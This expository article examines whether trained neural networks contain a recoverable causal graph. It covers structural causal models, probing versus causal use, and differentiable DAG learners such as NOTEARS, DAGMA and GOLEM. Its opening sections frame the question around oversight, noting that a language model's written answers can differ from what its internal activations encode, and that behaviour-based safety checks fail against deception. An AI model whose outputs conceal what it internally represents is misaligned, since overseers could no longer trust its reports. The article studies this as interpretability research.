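# Can gradient-trained networks be shown to contain a recoverable causal graph?

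## What it would mean for a network to contain a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes stand for variables, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Scientists mostly draw such graphs from background knowledge and experiments. Algorithms can also estimate them from data, and some of these algorithms use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks.

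That overlap raises a question about networks that weren't built to find causes. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text without being given a causal graph or asked for one. But knowing what causes what can help with prediction, so the model may have formed something like a causal graph along the way. Whether anyone could show that it has, and recover the graph, is disputed.

The answer matters most to an overseer, the person or system that must judge what a network knows or whether to trust its output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deception. An overseer with a causal model could query it directly about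 what would happen to the building if a valve closed, or to the camera picture if someone tampered with the camera.

There is already evidence that a network's answers can differ from what its internals hold. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight older open language models on 80 yes-or-no questions. Each question described a world whose causal facts contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer followed from the description. The models answered between 35% and 53% correctly, which is about chance. Ding and Zhang also fitted a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Although it was fitted only on questions that agree with common sense, it recovered the right answers to the questions that contradict it about 97% of the time or better in every model. A yes-or-no answer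 is far less than a causal graph, but an overseer who saw only the written answers would have concluded that the models could not follow the descriptions at all.

### Structural causal models

Take a lawn with a sprinkler, and a gardener who never runs the sprinkler in the rain. It rains on 30% of days. On dry days the gardener turns the sprinkler on half the time. Rain or the sprinkler will wet the ground, except that on one day in ten a plastic sheet covers the lawn and keeps it dry. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, three equations describe all this:

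R = U₁ (rain)

S = (1 − R) × U₂ (sprinkler)

W = max(R, S) × U₃ (wet ground)

The U terms are independent noise, standing for everything the model leaves out. They equal 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. The graph has an arrow to each variable from every other variable in its equation: rain to sprinkler, rain to ground, and sprinkler to ground. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Because no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, this is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A structural causal model, or SCM, is a DAG together with an equation for each variable that gives its value from its parents and its own noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that the graph holds strictly less information than the equations, since an arrow shows that one variable depends on another but not how.

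These equations are causal because of the rule for changing them. The intervention do(S = 0) sets the sprinkler to off from outside. It replaces the sprinkler's equation with S = 0 and leaves the equations for rain and ground unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow into the sprinkler. The rule assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which could change without affecting the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this property autonomy in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), which uses a slightly larger version of the sprinkler example.

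### Three levels of question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A question at one level needs information from that level or a higher one, because a question such as "is the ground wet if the sprinkler is off?" has a different answer at each level.

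| Level | Question | In symbols | Chance of wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | We find the sprinkler off. Is the ground wet? | P(W = 1 \| S = 0) | 0.42 |
| Intervention | We switch the sprinkler off. Will the ground be wet? | P(W = 1 \| do(S = 0)) | 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | The sprinkler is on and the ground is wet. Would it be wet had the sprinkler been off? | P(W = 1 under S = 0 \| S = 1, W = 1) | 0 |

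Rain is more likely if you find the sprinkler off. The sprinkler is off on 65% of days, and nearly half of those are rainy, so the chance of wet ground is 0.27 / 0.65, or about 0.42. If you switch it off yourself, you learn nothing about the weather, so the probability of rain is still 0.3. The sheet is absent nine times in ten, so the chance of wet ground is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Computing the counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl's textbook chapter calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the noise from the evidence. The sprinkler is on, so it isn't raining, and the ground is wet, so there is no sheet. Action replaces the sprinkler's equation with S = 0. Prediction then solves the altered model with the noise fixed at the inferred values, and the result is that the ground is certainly dry.

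If one arrow is reversed, so that the sprinkler causes the rain, the equations can be adjusted so that all three variables occur together exactly as often as before. The reversed graph is physically absurd, but no record of sprinklers, rain and wet lawns could rule it out. The two graphs belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that observational data alone cannot distinguish. They still differ about interventions. In the reversed model, switching the sprinkler off makes rain more likely, and the answer to the intervention question rises from 0.27 to 0.42. A network that had learned the frequencies perfectly would predict the observations equally well whichever graph was true. Good prediction on data of this kind is therefore no evidence that the network has the arrow in the right direction, or that it has any arrow.

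Even a complete set of experiments can leave counterfactuals open. Pearl's chapter describes a drug trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. The drug may have no effect, or it may kill everyone in one half of the population, all of whom would otherwise have lived, and save everyone in the other half. Both explanations predict the same result for a trial of any size. But a patient who took the drug and died would certainly have died without it under the first explanation, and would certainly have lived under the second. An overseer who wants to answer counterfactual questions like this needs the equations as well as the graph.

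Pearl concluded in 2018 that learning machines were stuck at the level of association as long as they optimised some property of the observed data and made no reference to the world outside it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) keeps Pearl's three levels and still places ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning at the lowest. The argument holds as a limit on what purely observational data can settle, but it may not cover language models, whose training text is full of reports of interventions and their results, such as trials, repairs and accidents. These models now routinely answer "what if" questions, but researchers still dispute whether they use a causal model to do so or only draw on a great deal of text in which people discussed similar cases.

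### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which are random when training begins. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, and its gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on fresh data, often millions of times. The loss depends on how well the network predicts the targets, not on whether it represents causes.

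For a language model, the target is the next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The loss is small when the network gave the actual next token a high probability.

Most language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next as

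z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, in proportions that usually depend on the input. The term m(l) comes from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Attention can look only backwards along the text. Engineers call this restriction causal masking, but the name refers to order in time and has nothing to do with causal models.

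A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, including the residual stream. A probe takes these as input. Ding and Zhang used one of the simplest kinds of probe, which multiplied each activation at the last token by a fitted coefficient, added up the results and converted the total into a probability of "yes". They did not change the language model.

### The computational graph and the data-generating graph

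"The network's causal graph" is ambiguous. It may mean the computational graph, in which activations in one layer cause activations in the next. Every network has one, and researchers can read it from the code. McGrath and colleagues describe a transformer as a causal model in which the input serves as the noise terms, each activation is a variable, and the network's arithmetic supplies the equations. Researchers can also overwrite any activation and let the rest of the calculation run, so interventions on this graph are exact, which they rarely are in the world. The graph can still be hard to interpret. When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer in a language model with 7 billion weights, a later attention layer partly made up for the loss.

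The other meaning is the data-generating graph, the causal graph of the real-world process that produced the training data. In the lawn example, this graph contains rain, sprinkler and ground. The dispute is about whether a network contains a version of this graph, and having a computational graph does not show that it does. McGrath and colleagues explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

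The arrows in a network's computational graph can point in the opposite direction from those in the causal graph of what it models. If a network is trained to guess from the state of a lawn whether it has rained, activations that represent wet ground will cause activations that represent rain, although in the garden rain causes the wet ground. The network is still working correctly, because inference often runs from effect to cause and the computational graph follows the order of inference.

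In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) call the two notions within-model causality and behind-data causality, and they criticize earlier experiments for conflating them. In those experiments, each token depended on the token a fixed number of positions before it. A network that predicted well would learn to attend to that earlier position, so the experiments' design made its attention pattern match the true causal process, whether the network represented that process or just had a convenient way to compute the answer. Their own experiment shuffles the tokens and sometimes hides their common cause, to separate the two notions. A finding about the computational graph is relevant to the disputed question only if something links the activations involved to particular variables in the world.

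### Extractable, encoded, used

Someone who says a network "has" the data-generating graph may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

- The graph is **extractable** if someone can compute it from the network's outputs. An algorithm that puts questions to the network and returns the right graph would show this.
- It is **encoded** if someone can decode it from the network's activations or weights. A probe that recovers it on new inputs, and fails on suitable controls, would show this.
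- It is **used** if the network's answers depend on it. Altering the encoded graph, and finding that the answers change as the altered graph implies, would show this.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains the best-known result about extraction. Richens and Everitt prove, for a broad class of decision problems, that if an agent keeps choosing well after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to rebuild an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to an agent that reasons about causes and to an enormous table listing the right choice for every situation.

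Some researchers would not say that such a table has a model of anything. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that could report the board in noughts and crosses perfectly by looking up every sequence of moves. They argue that it would be unhelpful to say this program models the game. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. An equally simple function of the raw input must not recover that state, since the model would then already be in the data. A simple function of the output must not recover it either, since the task itself would then have demanded the model.

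These are sensible standards for "encoded", but they don't require a causal graph. Li and colleagues deliberately define a model of the world's state and leave the effects of actions to later work. A network could meet all their conditions by representing that it is raining and that the sprinkler is off, without containing anything that corresponds to the causal arrow between the two.

A network can also encode information it does not use. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how readily researchers assumed that a successful linear probe reveals features the network uses. (Some of that literature uses "extractable" for information in the activations, which is called "encoded" above.) Ravichander and colleagues had already tested this inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using synthetic tasks in which they controlled how the probed property related to the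 task. Their probes recovered the property well above chance even when it was random noise. Large networks have spare capacity, and the smaller ones in the study encoded less of this irrelevant information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes in its review of this work that a language model's residual stream holds information beyond the next-token prediction.

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, one has to interfere with it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does this in small transformers trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode a distance, the current nesting depth, and which bracket was waiting to be closed. Erasing the activations that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket waiting to be closed made performance collapse.

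A network can also use information that a given kind of probe fails to detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations between images changes the predicted count, although probes detect little information about the count in those activations. A failed probe may only mean that the information is encoded in a form the probe cannot decode.

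Ding and Zhang also intervened on their models, with mixed results. In one model, they erased the direction in the activations that separates a causal question from its reversed twin. This shrank the difference between the model's answers to the two questions by 96%, while erasing a random direction changed almost nothing. That is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but it comes from 30 pairs of commonsense questions, and the puzzle was about questions that defy common sense. Pushing the activations along the same direction did not reliably change the answers to those questions. Copying in the whole state from a commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but the whole state contains much more than that direction.

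An overseer who wants to query a network's causal model needs more than any one of the three claims. A graph extracted from outputs has the same faults as the outputs, so it doesn't help if the network's answers conceal information encoded inside it. (Recovering that information is the problem called eliciting latent knowledge.) A graph decoded from activations may play no part in producing the answers, like depth in the bracket networks. And showing that some activations drive the answers doesn't tell the overseer which variables they represent or how those variables affect one another. To use the lawn network to predict what would happen if the gardener switched the sprinkler off, the overseer has to know which activations represent the sprinkler, rain and ground, and be able to set the sprinkler activations without changing what the network has inferred about the weather. The answer should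 then be 0.27. An answer of 0.42 would mean the network had treated switching the sprinkler off as if it were observing that the sprinkler was off.

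## How gradient descent can learn a directed acyclic graph from data

The graph of the lawn came from someone who already knew how the garden worked. An algorithm that estimates a graph starts instead from a table of data, with a column for each variable and a row for each observation. One common approach scores every candidate DAG on how well it fits the table and looks for the one with the best score.

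Finding the best DAG is difficult because there are so many candidates. Three variables allow 25 DAGs, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. The number grows faster than exponentially, and the search is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) reported that methods guaranteed to find the best-scoring DAG could handle only a few dozen variables. Approximate methods could handle thousands, but many of them added one arrow at a time and had to check for cycles after each addition.

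Gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no condition such as "this graph has no cycles", because the condition has no slope to follow. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function of the arrow strengths that equals zero exactly when the graph is acyclic. Their method, NOTEARS, was the first differentiable DAG learner, which is a method that uses such a function to find a graph by continuous optimisation.

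### A graph as a matrix of weights

NOTEARS stores the graph as a weighted adjacency matrix W. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and zero means there is no arrow. In the basic version, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise.

Suppose that rainfall X₁ raises the level X₂ of a river, with both measured as departures from their averages:

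X₁ = U₁

X₂ = X₁ + U₂

The noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The arrow from rainfall to river has weight a, and an arrow from river to rainfall would have weight b. The true values are a = 1 and b = 0.

NOTEARS predicts each variable from the others by using the weights in W, and measures the error with the function

F(W) = (1/2n) ‖D − DW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

where D is the data table and n is its number of rows. The first term is the least-squares loss, half the average squared prediction error added up over all the variables. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and multiplies the total by a constant λ, so that an arrow has to improve the predictions enough to pay for itself. The penalty also shrinks the arrows that survive. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the best value of a for the correct graph falls from 1 to 0.9.

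Minimising F alone does not produce a DAG. Rainfall and river level each help predict the other, so the graph at the minimum has arrows in both directions. The table gives the loss for unlimited data and λ = 0.

| Weights | Arrows | Least-squares loss |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | Both directions | 0.75 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | Rainfall to river (true) | 1.00 |
| a = 0, b = 0.5 | River to rainfall | 1.25 |

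Least squares returns a cyclic graph when cycles are allowed, because that graph fits best, but the true graph has the lowest loss of any DAG, so least squares recovers the true arrow once cycles are ruled out. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang (2020) prove in *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* that this holds for any two variables related in this way, provided that the two noise terms have equal variances. In general, whether the best-scoring DAG is the true one depends on conditions discussed in the next section, and changing the units of measurement can change which DAG scores best.

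### A smooth function that detects cycles

The function that NOTEARS uses to detect cycles is

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of variables, and W∘W is W with every entry squared. The squaring removes minus signs, so that a positive cycle and a negative one cannot cancel. The trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, and exp is the matrix exponential, which for a matrix A is the infinite sum

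exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix.

The entry of A² in row i and column j is a sum over all two-step walks from i to j, where each walk contributes the product of its edge weights. Aᵏ does the same for walks of k steps. The diagonal entries correspond to closed walks, which end where they began, and a graph has a closed walk exactly when it has a cycle. The formula subtracts the d that the identity matrix contributes to the trace, leaving a weighted sum of all the closed walks in the graph. No term in that sum can be negative, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles.

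For the river,

W∘W = [0, a²; b², 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. A closed walk between two variables must have an even number of steps. The diagonal entries of the second power are both (ab)², those of the fourth power are both (ab)⁴, and so on. Adding these up with the factorials gives

h = 2[(ab)²/2! + (ab)⁴/4! + …] = 2cosh(ab) − 2

This is zero only if a or b is zero. For the least-squares weights, a = 1 and b = 0.5, it is about 0.255.

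Zheng and colleagues considered adding up the powers without the factorials, but that sum converges only if the weights are small enough, and stopping after d terms can produce numbers too large for a computer to store accurately. With the factorials, the sum is the matrix exponential, which is finite for every matrix. Computing it takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables.

### The augmented Lagrangian and the threshold

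The problem is now to minimise F(W) subject to h(W) = 0. NOTEARS solves it by the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that turns one constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Each of these minimises

F(W) + αh(W) + (ρ/2)h(W)²

The last two terms charge for cycles, at rates set by the numbers α and ρ. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Minimise the expression for the current α and ρ, and increase ρ if h has not fallen enough.
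2. Add ρh(W) to α, so that any cycles that remain cost more in the next round.
3. Stop once h is below a small tolerance such as 10⁻⁸.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm typically needed fewer than ten rounds, and the whole program took about 50 lines of Python. Each round adjusts all the weights together, whereas a greedy search chooses one arrow at a time. The problem is still non-convex, so the algorithm may stop at a local minimum that is not the best solution.

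Stopping at 10⁻⁸ leaves many weights that are tiny but not zero. NOTEARS therefore sets every weight smaller than 0.3 in absolute value to zero, which removes the remaining cycles and some false arrows. Zheng and colleagues call 0.3 a suboptimal but reasonable choice. This threshold suited their simulations, where every true weight was between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, but real data may not have such a gap between the weights of true arrows and noise.

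"DAGs with NO TEARS" also compares its results with those of an exact solver on graphs of ten variables. With about 20 arrows, 1,000 observations and no L1 penalty, the best (lowest) possible score was 4.97 and NOTEARS reached 5.02. With about 40 arrows, close to the maximum of 45, and a strong L1 penalty, the best score was 18.29. NOTEARS reached 18.69 before thresholding and 29.91 after it. The optimiser had come close to the best score, but thresholding then removed weights that were necessary for a good fit.

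### Why the slope disappears at every DAG

The gradient of h with respect to the weight of the arrow from i to j is twice that weight multiplied by the total weight of all the walks leading back from j to i. The constraint therefore acts only on arrows that are part of a cycle. A DAG has no cycles, so every entry of the gradient is zero. For the river, the derivative of h is 2b·sinh(ab) with respect to a and 2a·sinh(ab) with respect to b, and both are zero if either weight is zero.

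Wei, Gao and Yu (2020), in *DAGs with No Fears*, proved that the gradient of the acyclicity constraint is zero exactly when the graph is acyclic, contrary to a remark by Zheng and colleagues. They also proved that the usual description of a constrained optimum therefore fails. At such an optimum, the gradient of the constraint offsets the gradient of the loss. But at a DAG the constraint's gradient is zero, so the two can balance only if the loss gradient is also zero, which would mean that the constraint was never needed.

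In the river example, increasing b slightly from zero at the true graph lowers the loss at a rate of 1, while the gradient of h there is zero. The optimiser therefore always leaves b a little above zero. With the squared penalty alone, b settles at about (1/(2ρ))^(1/3). That is 0.008 when ρ is a million and 0.00008 when ρ is a trillion, so ρ must increase a thousandfold to make b ten times smaller. Wei and colleagues use this vanishing gradient to explain why NOTEARS never reaches an exactly acyclic graph, even with ρ near 10¹⁶.

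This removes the reason for choosing the augmented Lagrangian, which was a theorem that ρ need not grow without limit. The theorem requires the constraint to have a nonzero gradient at the solution. Ng, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* that NOTEARS fails this requirement, and that in practice it behaves much like the simpler method that uses only the squared penalty. A huge ρ turns the function being minimised into a narrow valley with very steep sides, where steps short enough to avoid bouncing from side to side make almost no progress along the floor.

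Some optimisers work better than others. On graphs of 100 variables, gradient descent with momentum broke down when ρ reached 10⁷, and a related accelerated method did so at 10⁶. L-BFGS, which estimates the function's curvature as well as its slope, did best on linear problems. Adam, which many researchers use to train neural networks, did slightly better when the equations were neural networks.

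The same property also helps, because if the gradient of h is zero only at DAGs, the constraint has no flat spots where the optimization could get stuck on a cyclic graph. Ng, Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the squared-penalty method converges to a DAG as ρ grows. They do not prove that it converges to the right DAG, or even the best-scoring one.

Wei and colleagues proposed two repairs. One uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, so that the gradients of the loss and the constraint can balance at an optimum. The other is a local search that runs after the main algorithm. It forbids certain arrows to break cycles, lifts unnecessary bans, and tries reversing arrows. Using absolute values did not give leading accuracy by itself. The local search typically cut the structural Hamming distance (the number of arrows to add, delete or reverse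 to turn the estimated graph into the true one) by half or more, whichever algorithm had produced the starting graph.

### DAGMA's log-determinant

Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, replaced the exponential with a different function:

h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d·log s

Here det is the determinant and s is a positive number that the user chooses. The function is valid only where the spectral radius of W∘W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is less than s. Inside that domain, it is zero exactly when the graph is acyclic. Outside it, the formula can give zero even when the graph has cycles. For example, if s = 1 and two variables each have an arrow to themselves with a squared weight of 2, the determinant is 1 and the formula gives zero.

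For the river with s = 1, the determinant is 1 − a²b² and the domain is where ab lies between −1 and 1. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the function equals −log(0.75), or about 0.288, slightly more than the 0.255 from NOTEARS. The function rises to infinity as ab approaches 1, so the edge of the domain acts as a barrier.

The two functions differ far more on long cycles. The exponential in NOTEARS divides the contribution of closed walks of k steps by k factorial, whereas the log-determinant with s = 1 divides it only by k. For a ring of 13 variables whose arrows all have weight 1, the NOTEARS function is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Implementations usually treat values below a cutoff between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ as zero, so they would accept the ring as a DAG. With s = 1.001, which puts the ring just inside the log-determinant's domain, the log-determinant is still about 2.35 for a ring of 100 variables. Bello and colleagues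 also found the log-determinant about ten times faster to compute.

Its gradient still vanishes at every DAG, but DAGMA handles the constraint differently. It minimises

μF(W) + h(W)

starting from W = 0 with μ = 1, say, and then repeats the minimisation with μ ten times smaller, each time from the previous solution. Bello and colleagues prove that the result approaches a DAG as μ approaches zero. For the river, the false weight b is then about μ/2, so it shrinks in direct proportion to μ. At μ = 0.001 it is about 0.0005, for which a squared penalty alone would need ρ to be about four billion.

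The optimiser's result can still depend on its starting point. For two variables, Bello and colleagues show that minimising h alone leads from any starting point to a graph with one arrow, whose direction depends on which weight was larger at the start. The data affect the result only through the score, which has to move the weights towards the right DAG before the constraint dominates the optimisation.

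### GOLEM changes the score

According to Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024) in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, most later work focused on better acyclicity functions and kept least squares as the score out of habit. Ng, Ghassami and Zhang's GOLEM is an exception. It assumes Gaussian noise and uses the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the data, as its score. This adds the term −log|det(I − W)|, which is zero for every DAG but usually not for a cyclic graph.

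With equal noise variances, the score for the river (lower is better) is the logarithm of the least-squares loss minus log|1 − ab|, apart from a constant. The true graph scores 0 and the reversed graph 0.22. The cyclic graph that had the lowest least-squares loss now has the highest score of the three, 0.41. Some cyclic graphs can still tie with the true one. For example, the weights a = 3 and b = 2 also score exactly 0, because they imply the same distribution of rainfall and river levels as the true graph. A small penalty on the weights or on h breaks the tie.

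GOLEM therefore adds λ₁‖W‖₁ and λ₂h(W) to the score with fixed coefficients, with no hard constraint or growing ρ. It still deletes small weights at the end, and if cycles remain, it removes the weakest arrows until the graph has no cycles. It took 12.4 hours to process 3,200 variables on a GPU, while the largest NOTEARS runs in the same study used 1,600 variables and ran on CPUs.

### Reading arrows from neural networks

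Real mechanisms are often not weighted sums. *Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (2019) introduced NOTEARS-MLP, which gives each variable its own small neural network to predict it from the others. An arrow's strength is the overall size of the weights that connect the parent's input to the first layer of the child's network. If all those weights are zero, the network cannot respond to that input. The strengths form a matrix, and the algorithm applies h to it as before.

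*Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) introduces GraN-DAG, which also trains one network per variable but derives the graph from whole paths through each network. It multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. A total of zero guarantees that the output doesn't depend on the input, but the total can also be nonzero when there is no dependence. For example, if an input feeds two identical hidden units with weights of 1, and these feed the output with weights of 1 and −1, their effects cancel. The output then doesn't depend on the input, but the total is 2, so GraN-DAG records an arrow.

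Part of GraN-DAG's accuracy comes from steps outside gradient descent. During training, it permanently cuts any connection whose total falls below 10⁻⁴. Afterwards, it regresses each variable on its estimated parents and drops any that fail a significance test. For graphs of 50 variables or more, it also selects possible parents for each variable before training. When Lachapelle and colleagues removed the selection and testing steps, the structural Hamming distance became much worse.

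Ruling out unlikely arrows before running NOTEARS also saves time. In *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a fast statistical method. It cut the running time by 79% but lowered accuracy by 8%, measured by a score that combines missed and false arrows. Their improved version halved the running time and slightly raised accuracy. They note that differentiable methods still sometimes produce a cyclic graph on large problems.

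### Interventions and time series

DCDI, from *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data* (2020), learns from experiments as well as observations. *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (2023) describes the set-up, in which each row of data has a label for the intervention that produced it, where 0 means no intervention. DCDI uses neural networks to represent the distribution of each variable given its parents, and fits them together with the graph.

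The lawn example shows why this helps. If the arrow were reversed, so that the sprinkler caused the rain, it would rain on 46% of the days when an experimenter switched the sprinkler off. But the experimental rows would show rain on 30% of those days, so the reversed graph would fit the data badly.

In simulations with ten variables, about ten arrows and linear equations, two versions of DCDI that did not model the interventions had average structural Hamming distances of 6.6 and 8.9, compared with 1.3 and 0.9 for the two full versions.

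DYNOTEARS (Pamfil et al., 2020) extends NOTEARS to time series. It fits one weight matrix for effects within a time step and others for effects from earlier steps. Only the first matrix needs the acyclicity constraint, because arrows from the past to the present cannot form a cycle.

These methods are still standard points of comparison. In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested 12 algorithms, including NOTEARS, GOLEM, NOTEARS-MLP, GraN-DAG and DAGMA.

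### Networks built to expose a graph

Every method in this family trains a new model whose architecture exposes a graph. Someone chooses the variables in advance, and each variable has its own column in the data and its own equation or network. The training objective penalises cycles, and the designers specify where to read off the arrows. None of these methods was made to inspect a network already trained for another purpose.

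A language model's inputs are tokens, and a single network with shared weights predicts all of them, so the model has no input for rain and no separate network for the sprinkler. GraN-DAG's path totals for such a model would describe only its computational graph.

Named variables would not be enough either. The least-squares model of the river has the right variables and unlimited data, but without the acyclicity constraint it keeps arrows in both directions. NOTEARS finds the true arrow because its designers required a DAG and because the noise in this example happens to have equal variances.

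## When data determine the causal graph: the identifiability theorems

NOTEARS could recover the arrow from rainfall to river level because the two noise terms had equal variances. Without an assumption of that kind, a model with the arrow reversed can generate the same data. A causal graph is identifiable under a set of assumptions if no model with a different graph meets those assumptions and produces the same distribution. More rows of data improve the estimate of the distribution, but they don't help us distinguish between two models that share it.

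Nearly every result below assumes causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. Suppose rain raises both the river level and umbrella sales, but the data record only the level and the sales. The two rise and fall together, so a graph with no arrow between them would wrongly imply that they are unrelated. An arrow in either direction would wrongly imply that forcing one of them up moves the other. No DAG over two such variables is the true causal graph, as Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013) point out in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, so an algorithm that has to return a DAG will return a wrong one.

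### Chains, forks and colliders

Patterns of independence in observational data can reveal some arrows. When A and C are each joined to B but not to each other, the arrows can form three basic arrangements.

| Pattern | Arrows | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A → B → C, or A ← B ← C | A and C are independent once we know B |
| Fork | A ← B → C | A and C are independent once we know B |
| Collider | A → B ← C | A and C are independent until we know B |

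In a chain from rain to river level to flooded fields, someone who knows the river level learns nothing more about the fields from the rain. A collider is a variable with two causes, and knowing its value can make independent causes informative about each other. Suppose rain and releases from a dam both raise the river, and the dam's operators ignore the weather. Rain and releases are then independent, but if the river is high on a dry day, the operators have probably released water.

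The fork and both chains imply the same independence, so they belong to one Markov equivalence class, while the collider is the only member of its class. Peters and colleagues cite the general rule, which Verma and Pearl proved in 1991. Two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. By this rule, the 25 DAGs on three variables fall into 11 classes. In the lawn example, rain and the sprinkler both wet the ground, but an arrow also joins rain to the sprinkler, so the collider doesn't count. All six DAGs that join every pair of the lawn's variables are equivalent, so independences alone can't distinguish the true graph from the other five.

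Graphs in the same class can imply entirely different effects for the same intervention. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a linear chain in which A affects B with strength b and B affects C with strength c. Raising A by one unit raises C by bc in the chain, but leaves C unchanged in the fork and the reversed chain.

Inferring a class from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that cancel. Suppose the dam's operators now cut releases by one unit for every unit of rain. Rain then raises the river directly and lowers it by the same amount through the releases, so the data show no relation between rain and river level. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, simulated equations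 of this form 100 times, with 500 rows each. They ran the standard algorithms PC, which tests for independences, and greedy equivalence search, which scores whole equivalence classes. Both returned the same wrong graph every time. In the dam example, that graph would make rain and river level unrelated causes of the releases.

Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence if the strengths were random, but a regulator works better the closer it comes to exact cancellation. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because researchers can't distinguish a very weak association from none in a small sample. They also can't fully check faithfulness from the data.

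### Two Gaussian models with the same distribution

A graph with only two variables has no colliders to help determine the arrow's direction. The table compares the true model of rainfall (X₁) and river level (X₂) with a model that has the arrow reversed. All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero.

| | Rainfall to river (true) | River to rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = X₁ + U₂ | X₂ = V₂ and X₁ = 0.5X₂ + V₁ |
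| Noise variances | 1 for U₁ and 1 for U₂ | 2 for V₂ and 0.5 for V₁ |
| Variance of rainfall | 1 | 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Variance of river level | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Covariance | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Average rainfall under do(X₂ = 2) | 0 | 1 |

The variances and the covariance determine a two-variable Gaussian distribution with zero means, so the two models generate the same data. The rival also has independent noise terms, as an SCM must. Its V₁ is X₁ − 0.5X₂ = 0.5U₁ − 0.5U₂, which has zero covariance with X₂ = U₁ + U₂ and is therefore independent of it, because the two are jointly Gaussian. The models differ only in the last row, which observational data cannot check.

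A likelihood score can't separate them either if it leaves the noise variances free. The best likelihood then depends on the product of the noise variances, which is 1 for both the true model (1 × 1) and the rival (2 × 0.5). The least-squares score in NOTEARS depends on their sum, which is 2 for the true model and 2.5 for the rival, so the true arrow scored better.

### Assumptions that break the tie

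Peters and Bühlmann proved that if every equation is linear and every noise term is Gaussian with the same variance, the distribution determines the whole graph and all its weights. The rival model violates the equal-variance condition because its noise variances are 2 and 0.5.

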